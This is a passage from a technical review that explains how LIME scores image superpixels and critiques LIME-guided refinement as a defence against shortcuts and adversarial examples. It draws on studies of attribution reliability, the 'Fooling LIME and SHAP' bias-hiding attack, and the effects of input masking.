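6. Read off the linear model's coefficients. There is one for each superpixel, and it serves as that superpixel's score.

In symbols, suppose there are $d$ superpixels. Copy $i$ has a list $z_i$ of ones (visible) and zeros (hidden), a count $s_i$ of hidden superpixels, and a recorded output $y_i$. The weight and the fit are

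$$\pi_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\big(1-\sqrt{1-s_i/d}\,\big)^2}{2\nu^2}\right), \qquad \min_{\beta}\; \sum_i \pi_i\Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2$$

The width $\nu$, 0.25 by default, controls how quickly the weights fall as more of the image is hidden. The software also adds a small penalty on large coefficients, which makes little difference when the copies far outnumber the superpixels. The original version by Ribeiro and colleagues first selects a few superpixels, ten in their photographic example, and gives the rest a score of zero. A positive $\beta_j$ means that the output for the class tends to be higher when superpixel $j$ is visible, and a negative $\beta_j$ means that it tends to be lower.

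### An example with three regions

Take a photograph of a dog on grass and cut it into three regions: the head $A$, the body $B$ and the grass $C$. Each letter equals 1 when the region is visible and 0 when it is hidden. Suppose the classifier's probability for "dog" is

$$f = 0.1 + 0.3A + 0.1B + 0.4C$$

LIME can use only the outputs for the altered copies, not this formula. With three regions, there are eight possible copies.

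| Visible regions | Output | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Head, body, grass | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Head, grass | 0.8 | 0.76 |
| Body, grass | 0.6 | 0.76 |
| Head, body | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| Grass | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Head | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Body | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| None | 0.1 | 0.0003 |

Hiding the grass always lowers the output by 0.4 (from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.8 to 0.4, 0.6 to 0.2 and 0.5 to 0.1). Hiding the head always lowers it by 0.3, and hiding the body by 0.1. A linear model with an intercept of 0.1 and coefficients of 0.3 for the head, 0.1 for the body and 0.4 for the grass therefore matches all eight outputs exactly, and no other coefficients do. LIME recovers these three coefficients, apart from a slight shrinkage if the penalty is switched on. The weights make no difference to the fit because every error is zero. Garreau and Mardaoui proved a matching result for any classifier that is linear in the pixel values.

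Real networks don't add up their evidence so neatly. Imagine a classifier that outputs 1 if the head and the body are both visible and 0 otherwise. Garreau and Mardaoui show that when all copies have nearly equal weight, the score of superpixel $j$ is

$$\beta_j = 2\,\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)$$

The average output over all copies is ¼. Over the copies where the head is visible it is ½, so the head scores 0.5, and so does the body. If quickshift had cut the same dog into four patches, all of them necessary, each would score only 0.125. The scores depend on how the image is segmented as well as on the classifier, which matters when a fixed threshold is applied to them.

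### The husky in the snow

In the best-known demonstration of how LIME can help find shortcuts, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of what the animal looked like.

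They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a wolf with no snow in the background and a husky in a snowy scene. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or background as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations of the same pictures, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The study had no comparison group that looked at the pictures again without explanations, but a rise from 12 to 25 is large.

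LIME showed that the snow affected the classifier's predictions, but the students used their own knowledge of wolves to judge that it shouldn't.

In a second experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues went on to remove the spurious features. Their classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It scored 94.0% on test posts from the same collection but only 57.3% on web pages about the two subjects, partly because it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". Crowd workers read LIME's explanations and marked words to delete. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier without those words, explained it again, and repeated the process for three rounds. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers had never seen those pages. LIME-guided refinement later applied the same cycle of explaining, removing and retraining to images, but in this experiment people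 decided what to remove.

### Three criteria in place of a person

Nayyem and colleagues and Wang and colleagues replace that person with three thresholds. Both papers use $\epsilon$ for the gradient threshold as well as for the attacker's budget. The two are unrelated, so $\gamma$ stands for the threshold below:

$$|\beta_j| > \tau, \qquad \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j}\right| > \gamma, \qquad \mathrm{Var}\big(\beta_j^{(1)}, \dots, \beta_j^{(N)}\big) > \delta$$

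The papers name these criteria irrelevance, sensitivity and instability. Irrelevance means a large positive or negative LIME score, so it also catches regions that count against the class. Instability is the variance of a region's LIME scores across $N$ slightly altered versions of the image. A region that scores 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in three versions has a variance of about 0.007, so $\delta$ has to be much smaller than $\tau$.

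A feature is flagged as spurious if it meets any one of the three criteria. The 2024 paper joins them with the symbol for "or". The 2026 paper has the symbol for "for all" instead, which must be a misprint, since its text reads "at least one".

With $\tau = 0.25$ and the other two criteria inactive, the rule correctly flags the grass in the dog image, which scores 0.4. It also flags the dog's head, which scores 0.3, but not the body, which scores 0.1. Feature masking would then remove both the grass and the head, leaving the network to learn "dog" from the body alone.

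The name "irrelevance" is misleading, since a high LIME score shows only that a feature matters to the model. The rule would give worse results for a better classifier. If a classifier relied only on the dog, with scores of 0.5 for the head, 0.3 for the body and 0 for the grass, the rule would flag the whole dog but not the grass. Nayyem and colleagues say that an irrelevant feature must also not be "task-relevant", and they give background artifacts as an example, but they offer no procedure for determining which features are task-relevant.

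### The reference model

Wang and colleagues added one in 2026. They run LIME on a second network, "a well-trained ResNet-50", and use its scores as a stand-in for what a person would consider relevant. ResNet-50 is a deeper relative of the ResNet-18 that they set out to make robust. Both networks can be scored on the same superpixels, because the cut doesn't depend on the classifier. According to their text, a feature with a high score counts as spurious only if the reference model doesn't support it. A formula to match the text would be

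$$|\beta_j| > \tau \quad \text{and} \quad |\beta_j^{\mathrm{ref}}| \le \tau_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

Suppose the reference model's scores for the dog picture are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.05, and set both thresholds to 0.25.

| Region | Model's score | Flagged by the printed rule | Reference score | Flagged after the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.3 | Yes | 0.5 | No |
| Body | 0.1 | No | 0.3 | No |
| Grass | 0.4 | Yes | 0.05 | Yes |

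The comparison with the reference model removes the dog's head from the flagged features and leaves only the grass, as intended. But Wang and colleagues describe this comparison only in the prose and omit it from their formula for the set of flagged features. Anyone who implemented the formula as printed would mask the dog's head.

The omission may just be a slip in the write-up, since a related defence that the same lead author had published in 2025 does include the comparison. In that paper, *Explainability-Driven Defense*, Wang, Uddin and colleagues subtract the ResNet-50's heat map from the baseline's and keep only the positive part. Their heat maps come from Grad-CAM, a different attribution method. With the numbers above, that subtraction gives zero for the head and the body and 0.35 for the grass.

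Even in the prose version, Wang and colleagues describe comparing high scores and steep gradients with the reference model, but not instability. The method would therefore still flag a dog's head whose score varied a lot between slightly altered images, however strongly the reference model supported it.

### Thresholds and the size of a patch

Neither paper gives values for $\tau$, $\gamma$ or $\delta$, or a method for choosing them. In the example, the printed rule flags only the grass at $\tau = 0.35$, even without a reference model, and flags nothing at $\tau = 0.45$.

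A threshold also means little unless the scale of the classifier's output is known. A score of 0.25 is substantial if the output is a probability, but may be trivial if it is a logit, which can take any value. The 2026 paper uses $f_k$ for probabilities in its loss and for logits in its theoretical analysis. It also doesn't specify whether LIME explains the predicted class or the true class when the model is wrong, and the two could give quite different flags.

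The number of superpixels matters just as much. When the contributions add up, as in the dog example, the scores sum to the difference in output between the full image and the fully hidden one, here 0.8. If the grass is split into two equal patches, each scores 0.2, so $\tau = 0.25$ no longer flags either. With 60 patches in the image, the average score would be about 0.013. A fixed threshold is therefore less likely to flag small patches than large ones, even though the network processes the image as before.

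This is a practical worry for CIFAR images, which have only 1,024 pixels, so 60 patches would average 17 pixels each, about four by four. Garreau and Mardaoui kept nearly all of LIME's default settings but changed quickshift's for CIFAR-10 to get larger superpixels. The LIME-guided papers don't mention superpixels. Taken literally, their formulas assign a score to each of an image's 3,072 pixel values. With LIME's default of 1,000 copies, a linear model would then have about three times as many unknowns as observations, so presumably the software grouped the pixels.

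How an image is divided into superpixels seems to matter. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019), Schallner, Rabold and colleagues replaced quickshift with three other algorithms on biological images and compared the regions LIME selected with regions a person had marked. The selected regions varied strongly with the algorithm, and quickshift's agreed least with the human markings.

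The instability criterion has the same problem. *LIMEcraft* (2021), which proposes letting users draw superpixels by hand, reports that noise can greatly change the superpixels, and with them the areas LIME marks as relevant. If the software cuts each altered image again, superpixel 7 in one version may cover different pixels from superpixel 7 in the next, and the variance of its score reflects both changes in the cut and changes in the model. Reusing the original cut would avoid this. The papers don't specify which approach they used or how they altered the images.

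LIME can also miss a shortcut because of how it hides patches. Filling a patch with its own average colour hardly changes it if the patch was already nearly uniform, as a few pixels of snow or lawn often are. The classifier's output then hardly changes, so the patch gets a score near zero even if the classifier depends on its colour. Patch-based methods cannot explain some shortcuts, whichever patches they show or hide. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". The red and green tints that Moayeri and colleagues added to CIFAR-10 images are also shortcuts of this kind.

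### Region scores and pixel gradients

The "or" rule combines LIME scores, which belong to patches, with gradients, which belong to single pixel values. Garreau and Mardaoui worked out how the two are related. For a smooth model, the score of a superpixel $J_j$ is roughly

$$\beta_j \approx \sum_{u \in J_j} (x_u - \bar{x}_u)\, g_u$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the image with every superpixel hidden, and $g_u$ is the gradient at pixel value $u$, averaged along a straight path from $x$ to $\bar{x}$. The formula is a fair guide for small networks but a rough one for large networks, judging by the overlap between the five highest-scoring superpixels under each method. Overlap here is the number of superpixels that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer to 0.71 for one with 12 layers. On larger photographs and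 much deeper networks, it was between 0.35 and 0.43, compared with about 0.05 for random choices.

The LIME score adds up signed contributions, so pixels in the same patch can cancel each other in the score even though an attacker can exploit them. Suppose two pixels are each 0.1 above their hidden values and have gradients of $+2$ and $-2$. They contribute $+0.2$ and $-0.2$, which sum to zero. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.03 raises the first and lowers the second, which increases the output by about 0.12. A patch can therefore have a LIME score of zero and still be very useful to an attacker. This is a serious limitation for a method aimed at adversarial examples, because non-robust features are often fine patterns in which neighbouring pixels have opposite effects on the output. The gradient criterion would detect such a patch, but it doesn't require LIME.

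Anyone implementing the rule also has to decide how to combine patch scores with pixel gradients. They could copy each patch's score to all its pixels and test each pixel separately, but the gradient criterion would then flag scattered single pixels. Or they could flag a whole patch if any pixel in it has a steep gradient, which would make large patches more likely to be flagged. The two options would produce very different masks, and the papers use the same symbol $x_j$ for both the patch and the pixel.

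### Pooling flags across a dataset

After flagging features in each image, Nayyem and colleagues "aggregate" the flags over the dataset into a single set. Pooling made sense for the newsgroup posts because a word is the same feature in every document. "Posting", for example, is a header word wherever it occurs. But the same pixel position can show different things in different images. The pixel in row 25, column 4 may be grass in one photograph, a dog's paw in another and part of a ship's hull in a third.

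Ribeiro and colleagues had already run into this problem when they tried to summarise explanations over many inputs. For text, they added up each word's scores. They wrote that images would need something comparable between superpixels in different pictures, such as colour histograms, and left that to future work.

If pooling means taking every position flagged in at least one image, masking the pooled set would soon blank almost the entire picture. Suppose each position has a one-in-ten chance of being flagged in any given image, independently across images. After 100 images, the chance that a position has never been flagged is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. Masking only the positions that are flagged often would remove less, but it would mostly pick out places in the frame where the object usually is, such as the centre.

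The 2026 paper drops the pooling step, and its criteria make sense if each image has its own set of flags. But its algorithm still passes a single set to the masking step, so the ambiguity remains. The 2024 procedure runs LIME on test images and uses the resulting flags in training, so if the same images are also used to measure accuracy, the test is no longer independent. The 2026 algorithm takes its flags from the training data instead.

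### Grounds for trusting the reference model

The method's only information about which regions should matter comes from its comparison with the reference model, a ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues write that their approach "does not require additional datasets or model architectures", but without this second network it could not distinguish the dog from the grass. The quality of the flags therefore depends on how well the ResNet-50 identifies the relevant regions.

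The comparison can miss a shortcut or flag a valid feature. Suppose the reference model has learned the same shortcut and scores the head 0.35, the body 0.15 and the grass 0.4. It then supports both regions that crossed the threshold, so nothing is flagged and the shortcut remains. Or suppose the reference model recognises dogs mainly by their bodies, with scores of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.05. It then no longer supports the head, which is flagged along with the grass. The comparison detects a difference between two networks, which is evidence of a shortcut only if the reference model is known to have fewer shortcuts.

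The ResNet-50 quite likely relies on the same shortcut. If it was trained on the same CIFAR images, it could exploit the same correlation between dogs and grass, and a deeper network is no less able to do so. Training on other data would help only to the extent that it shows dogs in different surroundings. The husky classifier relied on snow even though its features came from Google's Inception network, which had been trained on a large collection of photographs. This shows that good pre-trained features don't protect against a shortcut in the data. It doesn't show that Inception itself relies on snow, because the features came from an early layer and the 20 training images were chosen to mislead. Moayeri and colleagues also found that an ordinarily trained ResNet relied somewhat on backgrounds.

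The LIME maps that Wang and colleagues present as evidence for their premise don't help here, because the robust network in them is InceptionV3, not the ResNet-50 used to flag spurious regions. A ResNet-50 with standard training would itself have almost no robust accuracy if it behaves like the standard ResNet-18 that Hou and Liu tested. The ResNet-50's support for the dog's head shows that it uses the head too, perhaps through the same fragile patterns in the fur.

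A few checks would help justify the choice of reference model. One could test it on pictures with swapped backgrounds, or compare its highest-scoring patches with hand-drawn outlines of the objects in a few hundred CIFAR images. One could also replace it with a second ResNet-18 that differs only in its random starting weights. If the refined network were equally robust, the gain would not come from the reference model being better at identifying relevant regions.

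## How reliably attributions reveal what a model depends on

Comparing two networks' LIME scores is useful only if the scores show what each network depends on. The husky experiment is a weak test of this, because Ribeiro and colleagues had planted the snow themselves and knew what to look for. With an ordinary network, nobody has a list of the features it uses to check a heat map against. Judging maps by how sensible they look doesn't solve this. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that people who see a map highlight an object may conclude that the network uses the object when it uses something else.

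### Networks that have to use a planted cue

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, avoided this problem by building datasets in which only one cue could predict the label. They paired photographs of similar bird species and randomly labelled each image positive or negative, so the bird no longer predicted the label. Then they altered part of every positive image by blurring it, changing its brightness or hue, adding noise or stamping a watermark on it. Except by luck, a network could exceed 50% accuracy on new images only by detecting the alteration.

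About 70 of the 100 networks they trained were more than 95% accurate. These networks must have depended almost entirely on the region $F$ where the alteration appears, or would appear in a negative image. That region's share of the total attribution should therefore be close to 100%:

$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. If the scores were random, $F$'s share of the total score would be about the same as its share of the picture's area.

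None of the five methods tested, including LIME, consistently placed close to 100% of its attribution in the regions being measured. The best was SHAP, which divides a model's output among the features by a rule from game theory. On average, it placed 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image. The methods often detected a watermark better when the cue was its presence than when the cue was its absence. LIME can't easily add a missing watermark, though it can hide an existing one.

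Zhou and colleagues also computed attributions at intermediate stages of training. As a network's accuracy rose, its reliance on the alteration must have risen too, but the attributions mostly showed a faint or noisy trend, except for SHAP with watermarks. This is a concern for LIME-guided refinement, which uses changes in attributions between rounds to decide when to stop.

Another experiment made the birds partly informative again. If the labels are right 80% of the time, a network that sees only the bird can be at most 80% accurate, while one that sees the alteration can reach 100%. The Shapley value assigns credit by averaging how much each feature adds to accuracy when it comes first and when it comes second. Starting from 50% accuracy, the alteration adds 50 points if it comes first and at least 20 if it comes second, an average of at least 35. The bird adds at most 30 points if it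 comes first and nothing if it comes second, an average of at most 15. The alteration should therefore get at least 70% of the credit. SHAP followed the expected trend for watermarks, while plain gradients did so only on images that contained a watermark. No method showed the trend for the other alterations.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing any attribution method before trusting it, by training a network that must use a known cue and checking whether the method finds that cue. Anyone using LIME-guided refinement could do this on CIFAR-10 by labelling images at random, stamping on a mark that predicts the label, and counting how often the features LIME flags cover the mark.

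### Known and unknown shortcuts

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what the shortcut is. The researchers planted three signals: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Each signal marked one class in a set of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. They considered a network dependent on a signal if adding it to images outside the marked class made the network assign more than 85% of them to that class. For a normal network, the figure was below 10% for every signal.

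The study tested four gradient-based attribution methods, but not LIME. It compared heat maps using structural similarity, a measure of visual likeness that equals 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, it treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything over 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of scores across the four methods when each map is compared with an ideal map that highlights only the planted signal.

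| Signal in the image | Network | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | Depends on the tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Tag | Normal | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Blur | Depends on the blur | 0.13–0.21 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.29–0.35 |

The maps located the tag fairly well but not the blur. The blur figures are somewhat uncertain, because the paper's appendix also lists scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for the hand X-rays on what looks like the same measure under another name.

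The second row is more troubling because networks that ignored the tag also had maps that highlighted it. With plain gradients on the dog photographs, the normal network's map matched the ideal better than the dependent network's did (0.76 against 0.71). A reference model with this problem would appear to use a shortcut that it doesn't use, so the comparison wouldn't flag it. LIME may be less prone to this error than gradients because it hides the tag and records the output, which should hardly change if the network ignores the tag.

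People who don't know the shortcut may look only at images without it. On such images, the similarity between the maps of tag-dependent and normal networks ranged from 0.32 to 0.75. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps would not alert a user to the problem. But for three of the four methods the similarity was at most 0.42, which is weak or little better by their own rule of thumb. So the maps differed, but a user without a normal network to compare against couldn't know what the difference meant.

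Their study of 200 people supports the same conclusion. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. For classifiers that depended on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 when people saw only predictions and 3 when they also saw heat maps, even if the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts. The median was 2 only among people who received both the warning and an explanation based on named concepts instead of pixels.

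Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the information is in the maps even if people can't see it. For each of three planted artefacts, they trained 100 networks that depended on the artefact and 100 normal ones on simple pictures of shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to tell the two kinds apart from their heat maps, using 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on the other 30 of each. Chance accuracy was 50%, and the classifier reached 72% to 83% on flat shapes and at least 98% on three-dimensional ones. On three-dimensional shapes, it was just as accurate for images that contained no artefact and belonged to other classes.

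This is good evidence that a shortcut can leave traces throughout a network's attributions. But the classifier needed 140 networks with known answers to learn how one type of artefact changes an attribution map. LIME-guided refinement has only three fixed thresholds and one reference model, so it can't use such traces in the same way.

### Noise, patches and fill colours in LIME

LIME also gives different scores when run twice on the same image and network, because it chooses its altered copies at random. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the scores converge as the number of copies grows, but their theorem requires a number of copies proportional to $d^7 e^{4/\nu^2}$, where $d$ is the number of superpixels and $\nu$ is the width of the weighting. At the default width of 0.25, the exponential factor alone is about $6 \times 10^{27}$. LIME needs far fewer copies than that in practice, so we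 can't use the theorem to judge whether the default of 1,000 is enough.

If all copies have equal weight and the linear model typically misses the network's output by $s$, the random error in each score is about $2s/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ copies. With $s = 0.2$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the error is about 0.013, roughly the same as the average score in the earlier example of a dog picture cut into 60 patches. A score of 0.25 would still stand out, but a threshold low enough to flag typical patches would flag different ones on each run. Sampling noise also adds about 0.00016 to the variance used by the instability criterion, even when the network's behaviour is perfectly stable.

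LIME gives each patch of an image a single score, so the division into patches can hide a shortcut. If the hospital tag shares a patch with part of the hand, LIME scores the two together. Adebayo and colleagues ran several segmentation algorithms on their altered images as part of a check on a concept-based method. The algorithms isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and were ineffective for the stripes and the blur. *LIMEcraft* reports that automatic division also fails when one object partly covers another.

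The score also depends on the fill colour. The default is the patch's own average colour, which gives a uniformly green patch a score of zero because the patch doesn't change. If the patch has 17 pixels with a green value of 0.6, and a linear model gives each a weight of 0.01, filling it with black gives a score of $17 \times 0.01 \times 0.6 \approx 0.10$. But with a black fill, a shortcut that is already black scores zero. Users have to choose a fill colour without knowing which shortcuts it will hide.

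Most of LIME's perturbed copies also look very unlike real photographs. With 60 superpixels, almost every copy has between 18 and 42 hidden patches. LIME is meant to describe the model near one image, but the pictures it uses are typically half blank. Hiding a patch can change a pixel by several tenths on a 0-to-1 scale, whereas an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change it by only 0.03. A network's response to large blank areas may therefore not predict well how it responds to small perturbations.

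### Hiding a bias from LIME

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how badly unrealistic copies can mislead LIME. Their experiments used tables of data about people, for which LIME adds random noise to the features instead of hiding patches. They built a classifier $e$ from two others:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

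The biased classifier $f$ used only race or gender, while the harmless one, $\psi$, used unrelated features. Slack and colleagues chose between them with a detector trained to distinguish real records from LIME's noisy copies. Real people therefore got the biased decision, while nearly all of LIME's queries went to the harmless classifier.

On COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 criminal defendants, LIME ranked an irrelevant feature first for every test record. In one example, the score for race went from −0.42 to 0 and the irrelevant feature's score went from 0 to 0.42. Yet the combined classifier made the same prediction as the biased one on every real test record. The attack also succeeded for every test record in a dataset on crime in US communities and for 91% of those in a German credit dataset. It worked reliably only when the detector's F1 score (a combined measure of its misses and false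 alarms) was above about 0.8.

A model's behaviour on the altered copies LIME makes of an input can be unrelated to its behaviour on real inputs. Nobody running LIME-guided refinement is trying to deceive LIME, but training on partly blanked images could accidentally produce a milder version of this mismatch. A network might learn to cope with blank patches, which would lower its LIME scores, while still using the grass whenever it is visible.

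More realistic copies partly fix this problem. In *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling*, Saito, Capel and colleagues (2020) trained a generator to produce realistic records and discarded the least realistic ones. The table shows how often LIME then ranked the sensitive feature first. The last column gives the results when the attacker used the new generator to train the detector.

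| Dataset | Ordinary LIME | Realistic copies | Realistic copies, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0% | 99.9% | 84.3% |
| German credit | 0% | 60.8% | 28.8% |
| Communities and crime | 0% | 7.0% | 6.2% |

The sensitive feature, one of 100 in the communities data, reached the top ten in 84% of cases, up from 9%. But a method that flags only the highest scores would usually have missed it. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes another defence against the same attack.

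*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) applies a similar idea to images, filling hidden regions with synthetic content instead of grey. This makes the copies more realistic, but it may not help find backgrounds that act as shortcuts. If a hidden patch has grass on every side, the generator will probably fill it with more grass, and the network's output will hardly change.

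### How adversarial training changes attributions

Adversarial training itself makes attributions cleaner. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, explain why for models with a single layer. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, let the score be $w \cdot x$, and let the loss be $g(-y\,w \cdot x)$, where $g$ is an increasing convex function. The worst per-pixel attack shifts every feature by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction. After such an attack, a training step changes weight $w_i$ in proportion to

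$$g' \cdot \big(y x_i - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)\big)$$

The average of $y x_i$ measures how strongly feature $i$ predicts the label. If two features have positive weights and strengths of 0.5 and 0.03, ordinary training tends to increase both weights. In adversarial training with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the average updates to the weights are roughly proportional to $0.4$ and $-0.07$, so the strong feature's weight still grows while the weak feature's shrinks towards zero. Having fewer large weights gives a model fewer large attributions.

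Chalasani and colleagues found the same effect in deeper networks trained on small images of digits and clothing, with little or no loss of clean accuracy at a suitable budget. Penalising the sum of the absolute weights worked almost as well for single-layer models but much less well for the deeper networks. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) also examines why these maps are sparse. *Robust Explainability* (2021) reports that training against attacks bounded by Euclidean distance emphasised important features better, while training against attacks bounded per pixel identified unimportant ones better.

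LIME-guided refinement includes adversarial training, so its maps might become cleaner even if the flags were random. A before-and-after comparison of maps is therefore weak evidence about the LIME part unless it includes a network that had adversarial training alone. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a finding by Shah, Jain and Netrapalli that gradients indicate the features a network relies on if it was adversarially trained, but not if it was trained in the ordinary way. If that holds for CIFAR networks, the gradient criterion is least trustworthy in the first round, when refinement starts from an ordinary network.

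Chalasani and colleagues also prove a result that seems to favour attribution-guided training. For single-layer models, ordinary training with a suitable penalty on unstable attributions is equivalent to adversarial training. The penalty uses *integrated gradients*, which divide the change in loss between two inputs among the features. Writing $\mathrm{IG}(x, x+\delta)$ for the list of these contributions, the relation is

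$$L(x) + \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\mathrm{IG}(x, x+\delta)\big\|_1 = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta)$$

The worst attack moves every feature in the direction that raises the loss, so all the contributions have the same sign and add up to the total increase. Penalising their sum is then the same as training on the attacked input. Attributions can provide robustness in this case, but only because the penalty includes a search for the worst perturbation, which removing high-scoring patches does not involve.

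The equivalence disappears under a different definition of stability. The gradient of a linear score $w \cdot x$ is $w$ at every input, so its gradient map is perfectly stable. An attacker can still change the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, which may be very large. The stability of a gradient map depends on how quickly the gradient changes between inputs, while vulnerability to a small attack depends mainly on how large the gradient is.

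This distinction matters because gradient maps can be stabilised with almost no extra computation. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, did so by training with a larger learning rate. They argue that larger steps steer training towards networks whose gradients change more slowly from input to input. As the linear model shows, such a network can still be easy to attack.

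## Masking the flagged features

Once LIME-guided refinement has a set of flagged features, it removes them from the training images. Wang and colleagues do this by multiplying each image by a mask:

$$m_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if feature } j \text{ is flagged} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad x^{\mathrm{masked}} = x \odot m$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so unflagged pixels keep their values and flagged ones become 0. A value of 0 is black if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but it is the dataset's average colour if the software first subtracts that average from every image, as many programs do. The label stays the same.

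### One image through the mask

If the method flags only the grass in the photograph of the dog, masking changes a grass pixel's green value from, say, 0.6 to 0 and leaves the dog against a black background. The network can't learn "dog" from the grass in this picture, so it has to rely more on the head and body. If the method also flags the head, as the printed rule would, only the body remains.

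Masking the grass doesn't remove the network's learned response to it, however. In a linear model with score $w \cdot x$, each training step changes the weight $w_j$ in proportion to $x_j$, so the weight doesn't change when $x_j$ is 0. Wang and colleagues' algorithm starts from a network already trained on unmasked photographs, so the old weight on grass would still affect predictions on unmasked photographs at test time. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights a little at every step, would reduce it only gradually. In a convolutional network such as ResNet-18, the same weights process every part of the image, so they keep changing, but the masked images still don't train the network to stop responding to grass.

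### Clues in the shape of the mask

The blanked area can itself become a shortcut. If the method tends to flag sky above airplanes and water below ships, the network can learn that black at the top means "airplane" and black at the bottom means "ship".

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, note that if a pair of sunglasses is cut out of a photograph, a viewer can still recognise them from the shape of the hole. They blacked out the main object in a set of photographs and measured how often a ResNet-50 still classified it correctly. For comparison, they destroyed the outline by cutting each mask into four pieces and moving the pieces to opposite corners. The network did relatively well on blacked-out sunglasses and obelisks, partly because black and grey are close to these objects' real colours. The mask's colour could also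 cause errors, such as frequently classifying a blacked-out prairie grouse as a "black grouse".

Masks of CIFAR-10 images can carry a lot of information about the class. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) used gradient-based attributions to mark the most important pixels in each image, then trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, without pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. LIME's patches are coarser and would probably reveal a different amount of information about the class, but nobody has measured this for LIME-guided refinement.

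Anything the network learns from the shape of the black masks is useless on unmasked test images. On masked test images, it can raise accuracy without making the network any better at recognising objects.

Black patches are also unlike anything in ordinary photographs, and *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) warns that masking can cause a distribution shift of its own. Training on masked images gets a network used to the patches, but Balasubramanian and Feizi found that networks trained with grey patches still relied on the mask's shape for some classes. A less recognisable filling helps more. Rong and colleagues estimated each missing pixel from its neighbours, weighting each adjacent pixel by 1/6 and each diagonal one by 1/12, and added a little noise. A small network could detect pixels filled with a fixed colour almost perfectly, but was much worse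 at detecting pixels filled this way.

### CAIPI and corrections by a person

An earlier paper, *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018), used LIME in training without blanking features. It proposed CAIPI, a procedure in which a person corrects the classifier's explanations as well as its predictions. The classifier picks an example and predicts its label, and LIME highlights the parts that influenced the prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the parts that shouldn't have counted.

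CAIPI then makes several copies of the example for each marked part. Each copy keeps the label and the rest of the example but replaces the marked part with random content, an alternative value, or the corresponding part of another training example from the same class. CAIPI adds these *counterexamples* to the training set alongside the original and retrains the classifier.

The third kind of replacement would often fail to remove a shortcut. If nearly every dog in the training set stands on grass, the replacement background will probably also be grass.

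Teso and Kersting tested random replacement on 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. Each picture had a 4-by-4 patch in one corner, whose shade matched the label in the training set but was random in the test set.

| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 97% | 48% |
| One counterexample per image | 93% | 82% |
| Three per image | 92% | 85% |
| Five per image | 92% | 85% |

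One counterexample per image was enough to remove most of the damage. But the corrections were simulated and were always right and complete, so the experiment shows that the repair works once somebody knows where the shortcut is, not that LIME can find it. To even out LIME's random variation, Teso and Kersting ran it ten times and kept the parts it chose most often.

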